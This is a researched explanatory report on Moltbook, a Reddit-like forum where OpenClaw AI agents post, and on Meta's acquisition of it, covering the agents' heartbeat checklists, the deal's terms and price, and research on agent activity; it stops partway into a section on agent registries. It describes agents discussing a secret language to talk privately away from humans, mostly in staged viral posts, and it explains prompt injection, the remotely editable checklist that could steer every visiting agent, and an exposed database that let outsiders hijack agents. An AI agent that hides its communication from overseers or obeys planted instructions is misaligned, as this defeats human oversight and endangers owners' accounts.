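# Meta's acquisition of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

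## What was Moltbook, and how did AI agents use it?

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents write the posts and people may only read them. It works much like Reddit, with threaded comments, votes and a separate board for each topic. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Within days it drew press attention worldwide, and on 10 March Meta confirmed that it was buying the site.

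### The software behind the agents

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a simple chatbot, it does little more than answer what a person types. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to open a web page, send an email, run a command or change a file. It chooses each step based on the result of the last, so one request from a person can lead to a long chain of actions.

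Most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Steinberger renamed it twice in the week Moltbook launched. He had been calling it Clawdbot, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected that this was too close to its trademark, so he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January. Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot. Steinberger had never much liked the sound of that name, and three days later he changed it to OpenClaw. The British programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that by 30 January the project had over 114,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

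OpenClaw runs continuously in the background on its owner's machine. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenClaw passes text back and forth. The owner gives it orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Signal. Because it runs locally, it can open the owner's files, and it can use any account the owner has connected to it. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) recounts that people had it manage their calendars and answer their messages, and Willison mentions an owner whose agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Some people bought a separate small computer to keep the agent off their main one, but still connected the agent to their private email.

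Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills". A skill is a set of plain-language instructions, sometimes with one or two scripts, that the model reads when it has to do the relevant task. Moltbook reached its users as a skill.

### One agent's day

An agent starts using Moltbook when its owner sends it a chat message with a link to the site's instruction file and asks it to read and follow the file. The instructions include commands for saving the file and three companion files on the owner's machine, and for opening an account, reading, posting, commenting and creating new boards.

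The agent then registers through Moltbook's API, an interface that lets programs send requests directly to the site. It makes all its later posts the same way, and the site has no post button for human visitors. When it registers, the agent receives an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it post or otherwise act as the agent. The agent also sends its owner a link for claiming the agent, which the owner does by posting a code on X to prove ownership.

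The agent returns to Moltbook after its first visit through the heartbeat, a feature OpenClaw already had for chores such as checking an inbox. At a fixed interval, OpenClaw runs the model and has it read a checklist that the owner keeps on the machine. The default interval is 30 minutes, according to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. If nothing on the list needs doing, the model returns a set acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards without notifying the owner.

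Moltbook's instruction file had the agent add an item to this checklist. In launch week, the item required the agent to check whether four or more hours had passed since its last visit to Moltbook. If so, the agent was to download a second checklist from Moltbook's server, follow it, and note the time. For example, if an agent last visited at 9 a.m., OpenClaw would wake it every half hour, but the agent wouldn't return to Moltbook until 1 p.m. It would then fetch the second checklist and follow it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. On this schedule, the agent would make six visits in 24 hours without any action by its owner.

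The second checklist stays on Moltbook's server, so whoever runs the site can change what every visiting agent does next by editing one file. Willison noticed this at once and hoped nobody would ever compromise the site. The posts carry a related danger called prompt injection, in which someone plants text worded so that an agent reading it takes it for an instruction. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* explains that even a harmless-looking web page or message can carry such an instruction.

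Agents post to topic boards called submolts, named after Reddit's subreddits. Other agents vote on the posts, and each upvote adds a point to the author's "karma" while each downvote removes one. Many agents posted mostly on the default board, m/general, which appeared in every posting example in the instruction files. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that 63.4% of the 1.3 million posts they studied were on that board. They also note that agents received no payment or other reward for taking part. The agents were following the instruction file, which urged them to "be the friend who shows up", and models tend to follow the text they are given.

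Owners could also step in between heartbeats and tell an agent to post right away, on a given subject or even in given words.

### How often agents came back

Published accounts disagree on how often agents woke. The text Willison copied from the instruction file on 30 January gives the interval as "4+ hours", and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also describes agents waking every four hours or more. Schlicht said during the same week, when the site launched, that the interval was about 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues give the same figure in their description of the site.

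Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 successive dated copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They date the change in the interval, from four hours to 30 minutes, to 5 February. The four-hour interval therefore applied for roughly the first week, and Li's two weeks of data cover both intervals. Schlicht's early figure may have been OpenClaw's own waking interval, but that is a guess.

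The switch raised an agent's scheduled visits from six a day to 48, but actual schedules must have varied. An agent that joined in January had the old four-hour interval in its own checklist and would probably have kept to it until something replaced that line. With some Anthropic logins, OpenClaw wakes an agent only once an hour by default. Any owner can also lengthen the interval, limit it to daytime or turn it off, and has a reason to, because each waking is a full run of the model that the owner pays for. Other agents ran more often. The experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used its own seven-step routine and woke its agents every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent in a week.

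The agents also did not arrive in waves. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, searched the site's first week of activity for a four-hour rhythm and found no dominant one. The agents could still have been following the four-hour setting, because each agent's clock starts when its owner installs the skill, which spreads thousands of agents' visits fairly evenly over time.

### What they posted

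Much of what agents posted was about their work. When the blogger Scott Alexander went through the site in its first days for Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the most upvoted post described an ordinary coding job done well. Other agents had left comments like "Brilliant" and "solid work". The second most upvoted post was a complaint in Chinese about memory. A model can hold only so much text at once, so agent software condenses older material into summaries, and details are lost. The agent called this "embarrassing", said it had opened a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first, and asked the others for tips.

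On m/todayilearned, an agent said its owner had given it remote control of an Android phone, and that it had opened Google Maps as a test and then scrolled through TikTok. The post included a setup guide, which Willison found really useful. On m/blesstheirhearts, agents told fond stories about the people they worked for.

Long exchanges about consciousness and a lobster-themed religion named Crustafarianism made the news. One owner said his agent had set up the religion's board while he slept. Alexander had his own agent join in, and its comments resembled those from other accounts, which is decent evidence that models write this sort of thing unaided. He still warned that a person might be behind any particularly interesting post, and several of the most widely shared posts turned out to be staged.

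### The founders

Schlicht built Moltbook by "vibe coding", or describing the software he wanted and having an AI write it. He wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. According to Platformer, he bought a new Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it, and explained to the agent his idea of a Reddit where only agents could post. He had named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg, whose company bought Moltbook six weeks later. He told the New York Times that he wanted his agent to have a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails". *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he put it more playfully on X, writing that bots should have somewhere to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

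*Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pieces together Schlicht's start-up career from his own posts. He says his high school expelled him for building tech products instead of doing homework, and that he skipped college to help take the video service Hulu out of its test phase in 2007. That same year he broadcast a 72-hour session of the game Halo 3 on the live-video site Ustream, and the traffic crashed the site. Ustream's founders took him on as an intern in 2008. By 2026 he was running Octane AI, which sells product quizzes and shopping assistants to online shops. Because some of those products are AI agents, Lichtenberg wondered whether Moltbook was partly guerrilla marketing.

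Ben Parr, the other founder who went to Meta, is a former editor at the technology news site Mashable and started Octane AI with Schlicht. Lichtenberg and Platformer both credit Moltbook's launch to Schlicht alone.

### The first week

On 30 January, two days after the launch, Moltbook's homepage showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. By 2 February it claimed 1.5 million agents, a number researchers quickly disputed.

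Elon Musk said Moltbook marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" refers to sudden, runaway AI progress.) Platformer notes that the screenshots he was responding to were fake. Within days, Karpathy conceded that many of the posts might also be fake, called the site a "dumpster fire", and warned people against running the software on their computers.

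Willison's remark that Moltbook was the most interesting place on the internet was repeated around the world as praise. It was the title of a blog post that also described a lot of the content as "science fiction slop". In the post, he admitted that he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw and named that class of software as the most likely cause of the next Challenger disaster. He said much the same to the New York Times a few days later. In the extract he reproduced in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, he is entertained by bots that prompt one another to talk like the machines in a classic science fiction novel, which he explained by saying they had been trained on such stories.

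Moltbook went offline around 1 February (Li gives both that date and 31 January), after an exposed database had let outsiders take over any agent on the site. It came back about 44 hours later, on 3 February. Moltbook had cancelled all the old API keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

### February and early March

After the restart, Moltbook's operators governed the site largely by rewriting the files that agents read, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used dated copies of those files to see what each change did. The operators introduced the 30-minute interval on 5 February. On 8 February they limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and new agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to four. On 14 February they banned cryptocurrency promotion in m/general. By 25 February agents had to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became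 visible.

Around 1 March, the operators replaced the checklist that agents fetched at each visit. The old checklist had eight steps, none of which was to check for replies to the agent's own posts. The new one had four steps, starting with those replies, and included a warning not to post merely because time had passed. Posts per day then fell by 48%, although the researchers had only a few days of data after the change.

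Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out the steps in the checklist and ignore advice placed anywhere else. The limit on newcomers supports the first claim reasonably well, or at least shows that a hard cap works. There is less evidence for the second. Their main example is upvoting, which the instruction file had long recommended but which became a checklist step only in March. The share of comments with any upvote then rose only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

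On 3 March, a week before Meta confirmed the purchase, Moltbook's own counters showed 2,852,409 agents, 1,772,183 posts and 12,125,773 comments in 18,738 submolts, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

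## What did Meta buy, and on what terms?

Meta bought the Moltbook site and hired its two founders. It has not disclosed the price, and its financial filings give only a loose upper limit on the cash it could have paid upfront.

### The announcement and the closing

Axios broke the story on Tuesday 10 March 2026, and Meta confirmed it the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Meta as saying it had "agreed to acquire" the site. Axios reported that the deal would close in mid-March and that Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would start work at Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), on Monday 16 March. Alexandr Wang, who used to run the data company Scale AI, leads MSL. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) notes that Meta was reorganising the division that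 month. The early coverage doesn't mention what jobs the two founders would do there.

Other outlets described the deal differently. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Meta "is acquiring" the site. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* describes the purchase as complete but gives a closing date that was still in the future. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Moltbook* (2026) first reports an agreement to buy, then discusses what Meta might do "now that it owns it". Most of this is loose wording. "Agreed to acquire" was the accurate wording on 10 March, because an agreement commits both sides to a sale but ownership normally passes only at the closing.

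Neither side seems to have announced the closing. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) described the deal in the past tense on 15 March, but it also reported that the founders were due to start the next day, so it is poor evidence that the deal had closed. Slightly better evidence comes from the South Korean outlet Digital Today, which cites Business Insider in reporting that Moltbook had introduced new terms of service by 16 March, a few days after the acquisition. The deal very likely closed around the planned date, but the exact day isn't public.

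### Who sold it

The seller was probably Octane AI, Schlicht and Parr's shopping-software company. The evidence is a short notice from the law firm Goodwin (2026), which says it advised Octane AI on Meta's acquisition of Moltbook. The notice doesn't give the price, the closing date or Octane AI's exact role.

Octane AI may have owned Moltbook outright, because Schlicht, its chief executive, built the site while running the company. Or Schlicht may have owned it himself, and Octane AI needed lawyers only to settle any claim it had on the site and to release its founders. The first reading is simpler and fits the notice better. If it is right, Meta's money went to Octane AI rather than directly to the founders. Octane AI's backers include the venture capital firms General Catalyst and Javelin Venture Partners. Moltbook would also have been a six-week-old product of an existing company, although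 SiliconANGLE and others called it a start-up.

Goodwin's notice refers only to the sale of Moltbook, so Octane AI does not appear to have been part of the purchase. Meta didn't get OpenClaw either. OpenAI had hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and the software remained open source with OpenAI's backing.

### What Meta said it was getting

The Next Web printed Meta's two-sentence public statement in full. In the first sentence, Meta said that bringing Moltbook's team into MSL would create new ways for agents to "work for people and businesses". In the second, it praised the team's way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory" as "a novel step" and said it looked forward to "innovative, secure agentic experiences".

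A directory here is a list where one agent can look up another. "Always-on" presumably means the list is available whether or not the agents' owners are at their computers. "Agentic experiences" could cover almost any product in which an agent does something for a user. "Secure" is a bit surprising so soon after the database exposure that had taken the site offline. The statement has nothing about the forum, the posts or any planned product.

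Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, misquotes Meta as saying that the platform introduced "novel ideas in a rapidly developing space". The full statement has "a novel step", and the phrase refers only to the directory. This small error turned a remark about one feature into praise for the whole site. It probably came from the Associated Press, which had paraphrased Meta using "novel ideas", outside quotation marks.

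Meta executive Vishal Shah gave a second account in a post for employees that Axios obtained. (The Decoder calls it a blog post, but Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* correctly describes it as an internal message.) Shah wrote that the Moltbook team had given agents a way to verify their identity and connect with each other on their owners' behalf. He called the result "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". The claim step on X links agents to their owners, though how much it could verify is a separate question.

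The Decoder reported that existing customers could also keep using Moltbook temporarily, with no end date. This was the only term of the deal that directly concerned Moltbook's users.

Shah's message and the public statement both present the list of agents as the valuable part, but only Shah's message mentions verification and human owners. An internal message is usually better evidence than a press statement of what a company thinks it has bought. However, this one introduced new colleagues to the staff, and executives tend to be generous about newcomers' work in such introductions.

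### What came with the site

Meta has confirmed that Moltbook's people were part of the deal. Buying a website would normally also bring its code, name, web address, user data, and network of registered agents, but Meta has not published a list of what it acquired.

Both founders were to join MSL. Bloomberg Law and Meta's statement refer to a "team", which may mean only the founders, as the coverage names nobody else.

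The code was probably worth very little to Meta. Schlicht's AI-written site took one weekend to build, according to SiliconANGLE, and Meta's engineers could have built something similar about as quickly. The name was harder to copy, because a few weeks of worldwide press had made it familiar to people who had never heard of OpenClaw.

The security firm Wiz found that a flaw had exposed data from Moltbook's user database, including private messages, more than 6,000 email addresses and over a million credentials, according to Cyprus Mail. Meta hasn't said whether it took over those records or what it may do with them. They would hardly matter as a customer list, since Meta (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that its apps had 3.56 billion daily users in March.

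Moltbook's counter recorded agent registrations, which are a poor guide to how many agents were active. Meta could not buy the agents themselves, because they belong to their owners, who can disconnect them at any time. Moltbook holds an account record for each agent and the checklist that agents download when they visit. Control of that checklist is the most unusual thing a buyer would get, because the buyer could use it to direct every agent that still visited. Neither the press statement nor the published parts of Shah's message mention the checklist.

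### How far it was an acqui-hire

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. The buyer pays the company's owners, offers jobs to the staff it wants, and often closes the product or lets it fade. Hiring the founders directly would give nothing to their investors, which most founders have, and the company might still own whatever the founders built while working there. Buying the company, or the relevant part of it, solves both problems.

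Much of the Moltbook deal fits this description. The founders had a start date before the purchase closed, and Meta's statement mentioned them first. The product was six weeks old and easy to rebuild, and Meta promised its users only temporary access. Octane AI's part in the sale also fits, since Meta was hiring two founders away from a company with outside investors.

The registry is harder to explain if Meta wanted only Schlicht and Parr, because Shah had no obvious need to describe it to employees as an achievement. OpenAI, by comparison, hired Steinberger and left his project, OpenClaw, open source. But anyone could already use OpenClaw's code for free, so OpenAI had less reason to buy anything. Moltbook's accounts and name belonged to somebody, so Meta would have had to pay for them even if they were only a minor attraction.

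Judging by the terms alone, the deal was probably an acqui-hire that included a product Meta had some interest in. The terms don't show why Meta wanted the founders or the registry.

### The price

Reports from the first week agree that Meta did not disclose the financial terms. Its quarterly accounts show only the total cash spent on "acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets" in the quarter, without listing the individual purchases.

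Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report it files with the US securities regulator, lists $372 million in cash spent on acquisitions from January to March 2026, up from $1 million a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported another $101 million for April to June. If the deal closed in March and Meta paid in cash that day, the price was at most $372 million. If Meta paid in the next quarter instead, the limit is $101 million. The price could be far below either limit, since both totals include everything else Meta bought.

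This limit applies only to cash paid by the end of June. Meta could have put off part of the payment, and at the end of March it still owed $2.17 billion for acquisitions of all kinds. That total was down from $2.69 billion at the end of 2025, according to the data site OpenCapital, but it could easily include a small new debt for Moltbook. Payment in Meta shares looks unlikely. Shares given to a seller would normally add to the value of stock in the company's equity accounts, and the line for newly issued stock that quarter shows no dollar amount.

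Another possible check is goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets such as software or a brand. Accounting rules don't let a buyer list a skilled workforce as a separate asset, so in an acqui-hire much of the price tends to be recorded as goodwill. Goodwill also includes amounts the buyer has yet to pay. Meta's goodwill rose by $214 million in the first quarter, which suggests a lower ceiling on Moltbook's price than the cash figure does. But this is a net change, and other things affect it. In the second quarter, goodwill fell by $1.34 billion even though Meta was still spending on acquisitions. And if Meta's accountants treated Moltbook as a set of assets rather than a business, the purchase would have added no goodwill.

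None of these lines would include what Meta agreed to pay the founders for staying. Money that founders receive only if they stay generally counts as pay, not as part of the purchase price, and in an acqui-hire it can be a large share of the total. Meta recorded $6.03 billion of share-based pay in the first quarter, so nobody outside the company could identify the awards of two new employees.

Meta can keep the price private because the deal was small for a company of its size. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose material information, which roughly means information a reasonable investor would consider important. Even if Moltbook had cost the entire $372 million, that would have been less than 0.1% of Meta's total assets, or about 14 hours of its revenue that quarter. Octane AI is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts that might show its side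 of the deal.

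## How many agents were there, and did they talk to one another?

The site Meta bought had far fewer active agents than the number on its homepage, and they rarely answered one another. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in early February. By 9 March, the day before Meta confirmed the purchase, about 120,000 had posted or commented, and only around 4,000 had done so in the previous two days.

### Counting agents and owners

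*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, is the best-known correction to Moltbook's agent count. In the exposed database, Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

Mass registration was easy because opening an account took a single request to the site's API, and Moltbook set no limit. A short script could repeat the request with a new name each time. The site also couldn't tell whether a language model was behind an account. Agents were claimed on X only after registration, so unclaimed accounts still counted toward the total. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune he could register a million agents in minutes when he tested the site. The article doesn't say whether he registered that many. If he did, and the counter included them, his test would account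 for two thirds of the 1.5 million.

Zerhoudi and colleagues checked 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and all but eight had exactly one agent, so the ratio doesn't mean that a typical owner ran 88 agents. Most of the 1.5 million were probably empty registrations that nobody had claimed, which would explain why the ratio is so high.

Moltbook may have had bot farms, although Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that it had none. One person can open many X accounts, and 98.8% of the linked accounts still had the default picture. Li found that four agents wrote 32% of the comments in a two-week sample, posting nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a script was working through a list.

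Counting only agents that posted or commented gives a better idea of the site's size. By 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues had seen 120,852 such agents, about 4% of the 2.85 million on Moltbook's counter that month. Of the 53,809 that had posted or commented at least five times, all but 3,918 had been silent for more than two days. That is a short absence, and it included a weekend, so some owners may have switched their computers off.

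### How often agents replied to each other

Several groups of researchers downloaded public posts and comments through Moltbook's API and used them to map the site as a network. Each agent is a point, and a link runs from one agent to another if the first has replied to the second.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined whether posting in Moltbook's first three and a half days was social or only looked that way. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compared a snapshot from 2 February with published figures for human networks. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered the first twelve days and looked mainly at who got the attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the largest sample.

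These studies and Li's all looked at reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways. If agent A comments on agent B's post and B never replies to anything by A, the link is unreciprocated.

| Study | Period | Active agents | Data | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 posts, 115,031 comments | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 links | Low (no figure in the text) |
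| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 posts, 192,410 comments | About 1% |
| Li | 27 January–10 February | 55,932 | 226,938 posts, 447,043 comments | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure is much higher than the others, partly because he counts replies to comments. If A comments on B's post and B answers, Holtz treats the link as returned. Price and colleagues and Li count only comments made directly on posts, so they miss B's reply. The population was also smaller in January, so two agents were more likely to run into each other again.

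Both datasets also had gaps, so the true rate was probably higher than 1%. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, and Li had about one in nine of the comments made in the period. A returned link is counted only if the sample contains comments in both directions, so missing comments lower the measured rate.

It was still low by human standards. Holtz cites 30–70% for human online networks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30–60% for online communities and 22% for Twitter. The Twitter figure measures who follows whom, so it isn't a close match, but even Holtz's 20% is lower than all of these figures.

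### Shallow threads and copied text

A comment has a reply depth of 1 if it answers the post directly, 2 if it answers one of those replies, and so on. Holtz found a mean depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5 on Moltbook, while human threads on Reddit commonly reach 10 or more when a conversation develops. On Moltbook, 93.5% of comments got no reply.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same over the longer period. In 85.6% of threads with any comments, nobody replied to a comment. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post, compared with roughly 60–70% on Reddit.

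In Holtz's data, 94.6% of posts got at least one comment, compared with 40.4% in the later study's data. The site had changed in between. When Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits on 5 February, the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments, and the share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32%.

Much of the text was also copied or automated. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and that seven texts accounted for 16.1% of all messages. One of them, an advert for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 64.1% of posts on m/general were strings of code for "minting", or creating, units of a crypto token. Since m/general held most of the site's posts, these strings made up about two in five posts on Moltbook.

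None of this proves that the agents were incapable of conversation, because the low reciprocity partly reflects their checklist. Until about 1 March, it had no step for reading replies to their own posts. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents began when one commented on a new post with few votes. An agent that works down a feed of new posts and then stops will produce many comments but very few exchanges.

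### Clusters and votes

Clustering measures how often two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other. Holtz found that it averaged 0.470 across individual agents, meaning that nearly half of the possible links among an agent's contacts existed. For the network as a whole it was only 0.043, because that calculation gives more weight to the busiest agents, whose many contacts were mostly not linked to one another. The median agent replied to just one other, while a small number of very active agents wrote a disproportionate share of the replies.

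Hou and Ji report that Moltbook had more clustering than nearly all the human networks they examined. They also found fewer connected groups of three than in a randomly rewired network of the same size, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. They call their clustering figure an average but print the formula for the whole-network version, so it is difficult to compare with Holtz's. Their finding on attention is clearer. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all replies.

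Upvotes were even more concentrated than posts. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every account has an equal share, to 1, when one account has everything. They found a Gini of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes.

Those votes are suspect, though. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although the study found only 15,083 active accounts. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to March, the highest score for any post was 7,858. Scripts had probably cast most of the earlier post's votes, and Moltbook had presumably deleted the post or removed those votes. In the later data, the top 1% of agents still got 43.5% of upvotes. But 97.3% of comments had none, and the agent with the most karma had written only four posts, so votes were a poor measure of what other agents found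 interesting.

### Whether agents influenced one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. (A different Li wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) They used a model to turn each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings, so that they could measure how far apart any two posts were in meaning.

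In one test, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the popular ones. On average they were not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. In another test, they compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on a post with the 20 it made after. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on.

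Li and colleagues also ranked agents by influence each day, giving more weight to replies from influential agents. The top agents kept changing. When the researchers posted on Moltbook asking agents to name influential users or notable posts, the agents didn't settle on the same answers, and some referred to things that did not exist.

The result on votes is the weakest of these, because over half of the posts on Moltbook got no upvotes and so gave an agent nothing to learn from. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites some evidence against it, an earlier finding that agents shift their content towards patterns that attract upvotes. The test on comments is stronger evidence, since an agent must at least have had the post in front of it when it replied.

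### Data from after the sale

None of the studies in the table sampled Moltbook after the sale, and Li and colleagues' paper is dated 19 February. Three later datasets cover that period. Among them, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) has data up to 29 March, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days, and researchers can split its records at 10 March.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), the longest study, runs to 31 July. It compares Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own boards. Moltbook had more comments per post (5.5 against 2.9), but three quarters of its agents posted without ever commenting on anything, compared with 59% of Reddit's users. In groups of three accounts, it was more common on Moltbook for one account to comment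 on two others and get no answer. Two-way exchanges were more common on Reddit.

This suggests that the one-way pattern lasted beyond the first few weeks. It is weaker evidence about the site under Meta, because the comparison combines data from all six months. Moltbook's counter had passed 12 million comments by 3 March, and Di Ciocco and colleagues collected 17.7 million in total, so most of their comments probably predate the sale.

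### Staged posts and the secret language

People had several ways to fake an agent's post. An owner could dictate the text, or skip the language model and send the post straight to the API with the agent's key, and anyone could make up a screenshot. While the database was open, outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz demonstrated by changing a live one.

Screenshots were the easiest to check, because a real post should also be on the site. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that never existed on Moltbook. Platformer lists a fake in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Another showed a test for proving that you were a bot by clicking a button 10,000 times in under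 a second.

In the most famous case, an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others proposed a secret language that only agents would use. Andrej Karpathy was responding to fake screenshots when he made his "takeoff" comment, which mentioned agents discussing "how to speak privately". According to Platformer, multiple viral posts about agents wanting to communicate privately seem to have been promoting commercial services. So one way to spot a staged post was to check who was sharing it and whether they were selling something.

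That doesn't mean people staged every post on the subject. Li traced six viral themes and rated this one "mixed" because its share of posts fell only from 0.75% to 0.48% after the early February outage.

Li's main method was to look at the timing of posts. Li reasoned that an agent acting only on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at odd moments. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. The result, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for a perfectly regular agent and rises as the gaps become more uneven. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

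None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous agent. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion started with agents that posted at irregular intervals. The affectionate phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instruction file. The first agent to post hostility towards humans had mixed timing, but the theme's share of posts fell to a seventh of its earlier level after the outage. Li takes this drop as a sign that people had been driving the theme.

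The timing method probably finds too few autonomous agents. An agent can wake up on schedule and still decide not to post. If it posts at random on half of its visits, its coefficient is about 0.71, and it has to post on more than three visits in four to get below 0.5. Moltbook's schedule change on 5 February causes another problem. An agent with ten four-hour gaps between posts before switching to the new interval and a hundred half-hour gaps afterward would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even if no human had intervened.

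Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, but they acted in bursts, often less than a second apart, which the researchers took as a sign of scripts.

Li checked the method mainly against the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, which fits with people operating them. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the regular agents came back first. Price and colleagues also counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when, according to Li, the site was down. Li acknowledges having no posts of known authorship to test the method on.

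The evidence that people faked individual screenshots is therefore good, but the 54.8% figure is unreliable. It is still unclear whether a person or an agent came up with Crustafarianism. Li sees human humour in the founding post, which announced 63 vacancies for prophets, but language models can easily write that kind of joke, and the agent's owner said he was asleep when it set up the board.

### What prompted agents can still show

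Some observers think Moltbook was informative even if people influenced many of the posts. Platformer argues that bots probably wrote much of the text, given its volume, and that what they wrote matched earlier experiments. Claude models, which powered many of the agents, were already known to drift into discussing consciousness when talking to each other. On this view, a person may have raised the subject on Moltbook, but it would probably have come up anyway.

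Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, valued the site because it "combines scale with the messiness of the real world". Earlier experiments were much smaller and more controlled. In 2023, for example, Stanford and Google researchers simulated a town with 25 agents. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the spectacle was "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)", but he still thought it worth attention as a live demonstration of known security problems.

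*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting et al., 2026) objects to comparing agents with people, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. This is a reasonable argument against calling Moltbook a failed version of Reddit, since an agent has no friendships to keep up and may need only one useful answer from another agent. But it doesn't show that Moltbook was a busy society, because most comments got no reply.

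The replies are probably the best evidence that prompted agents are worth studying. Owners could dictate a post, but they can't have written most of the millions of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify how one message relates to another. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2% and disagreement in 0.01%. The program was trained on human debates and may miss some of the ways agents disagree, but error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between support and disagreement. AI companies train their models to be agreeable, and the models seem to have been agreeable to each other on Moltbook too.

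## What could Moltbook's agent registry verify?

Moltbook could confirm that whoever used an agent's account held its secret key, and that somebody had linked the agent to an account on X. It couldn't confirm that software wrote a given post, or that each agent had a different person behind it. Meta singled out the registry when it explained the purchase, so these limits affect the value of what it bought.

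### What a registry has to do

*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a paper on the NANDA registry project, defines an agent registry as an authoritative system that stores agents' identifiers, descriptions of what they can do, information for judging whether to trust them, and logs.

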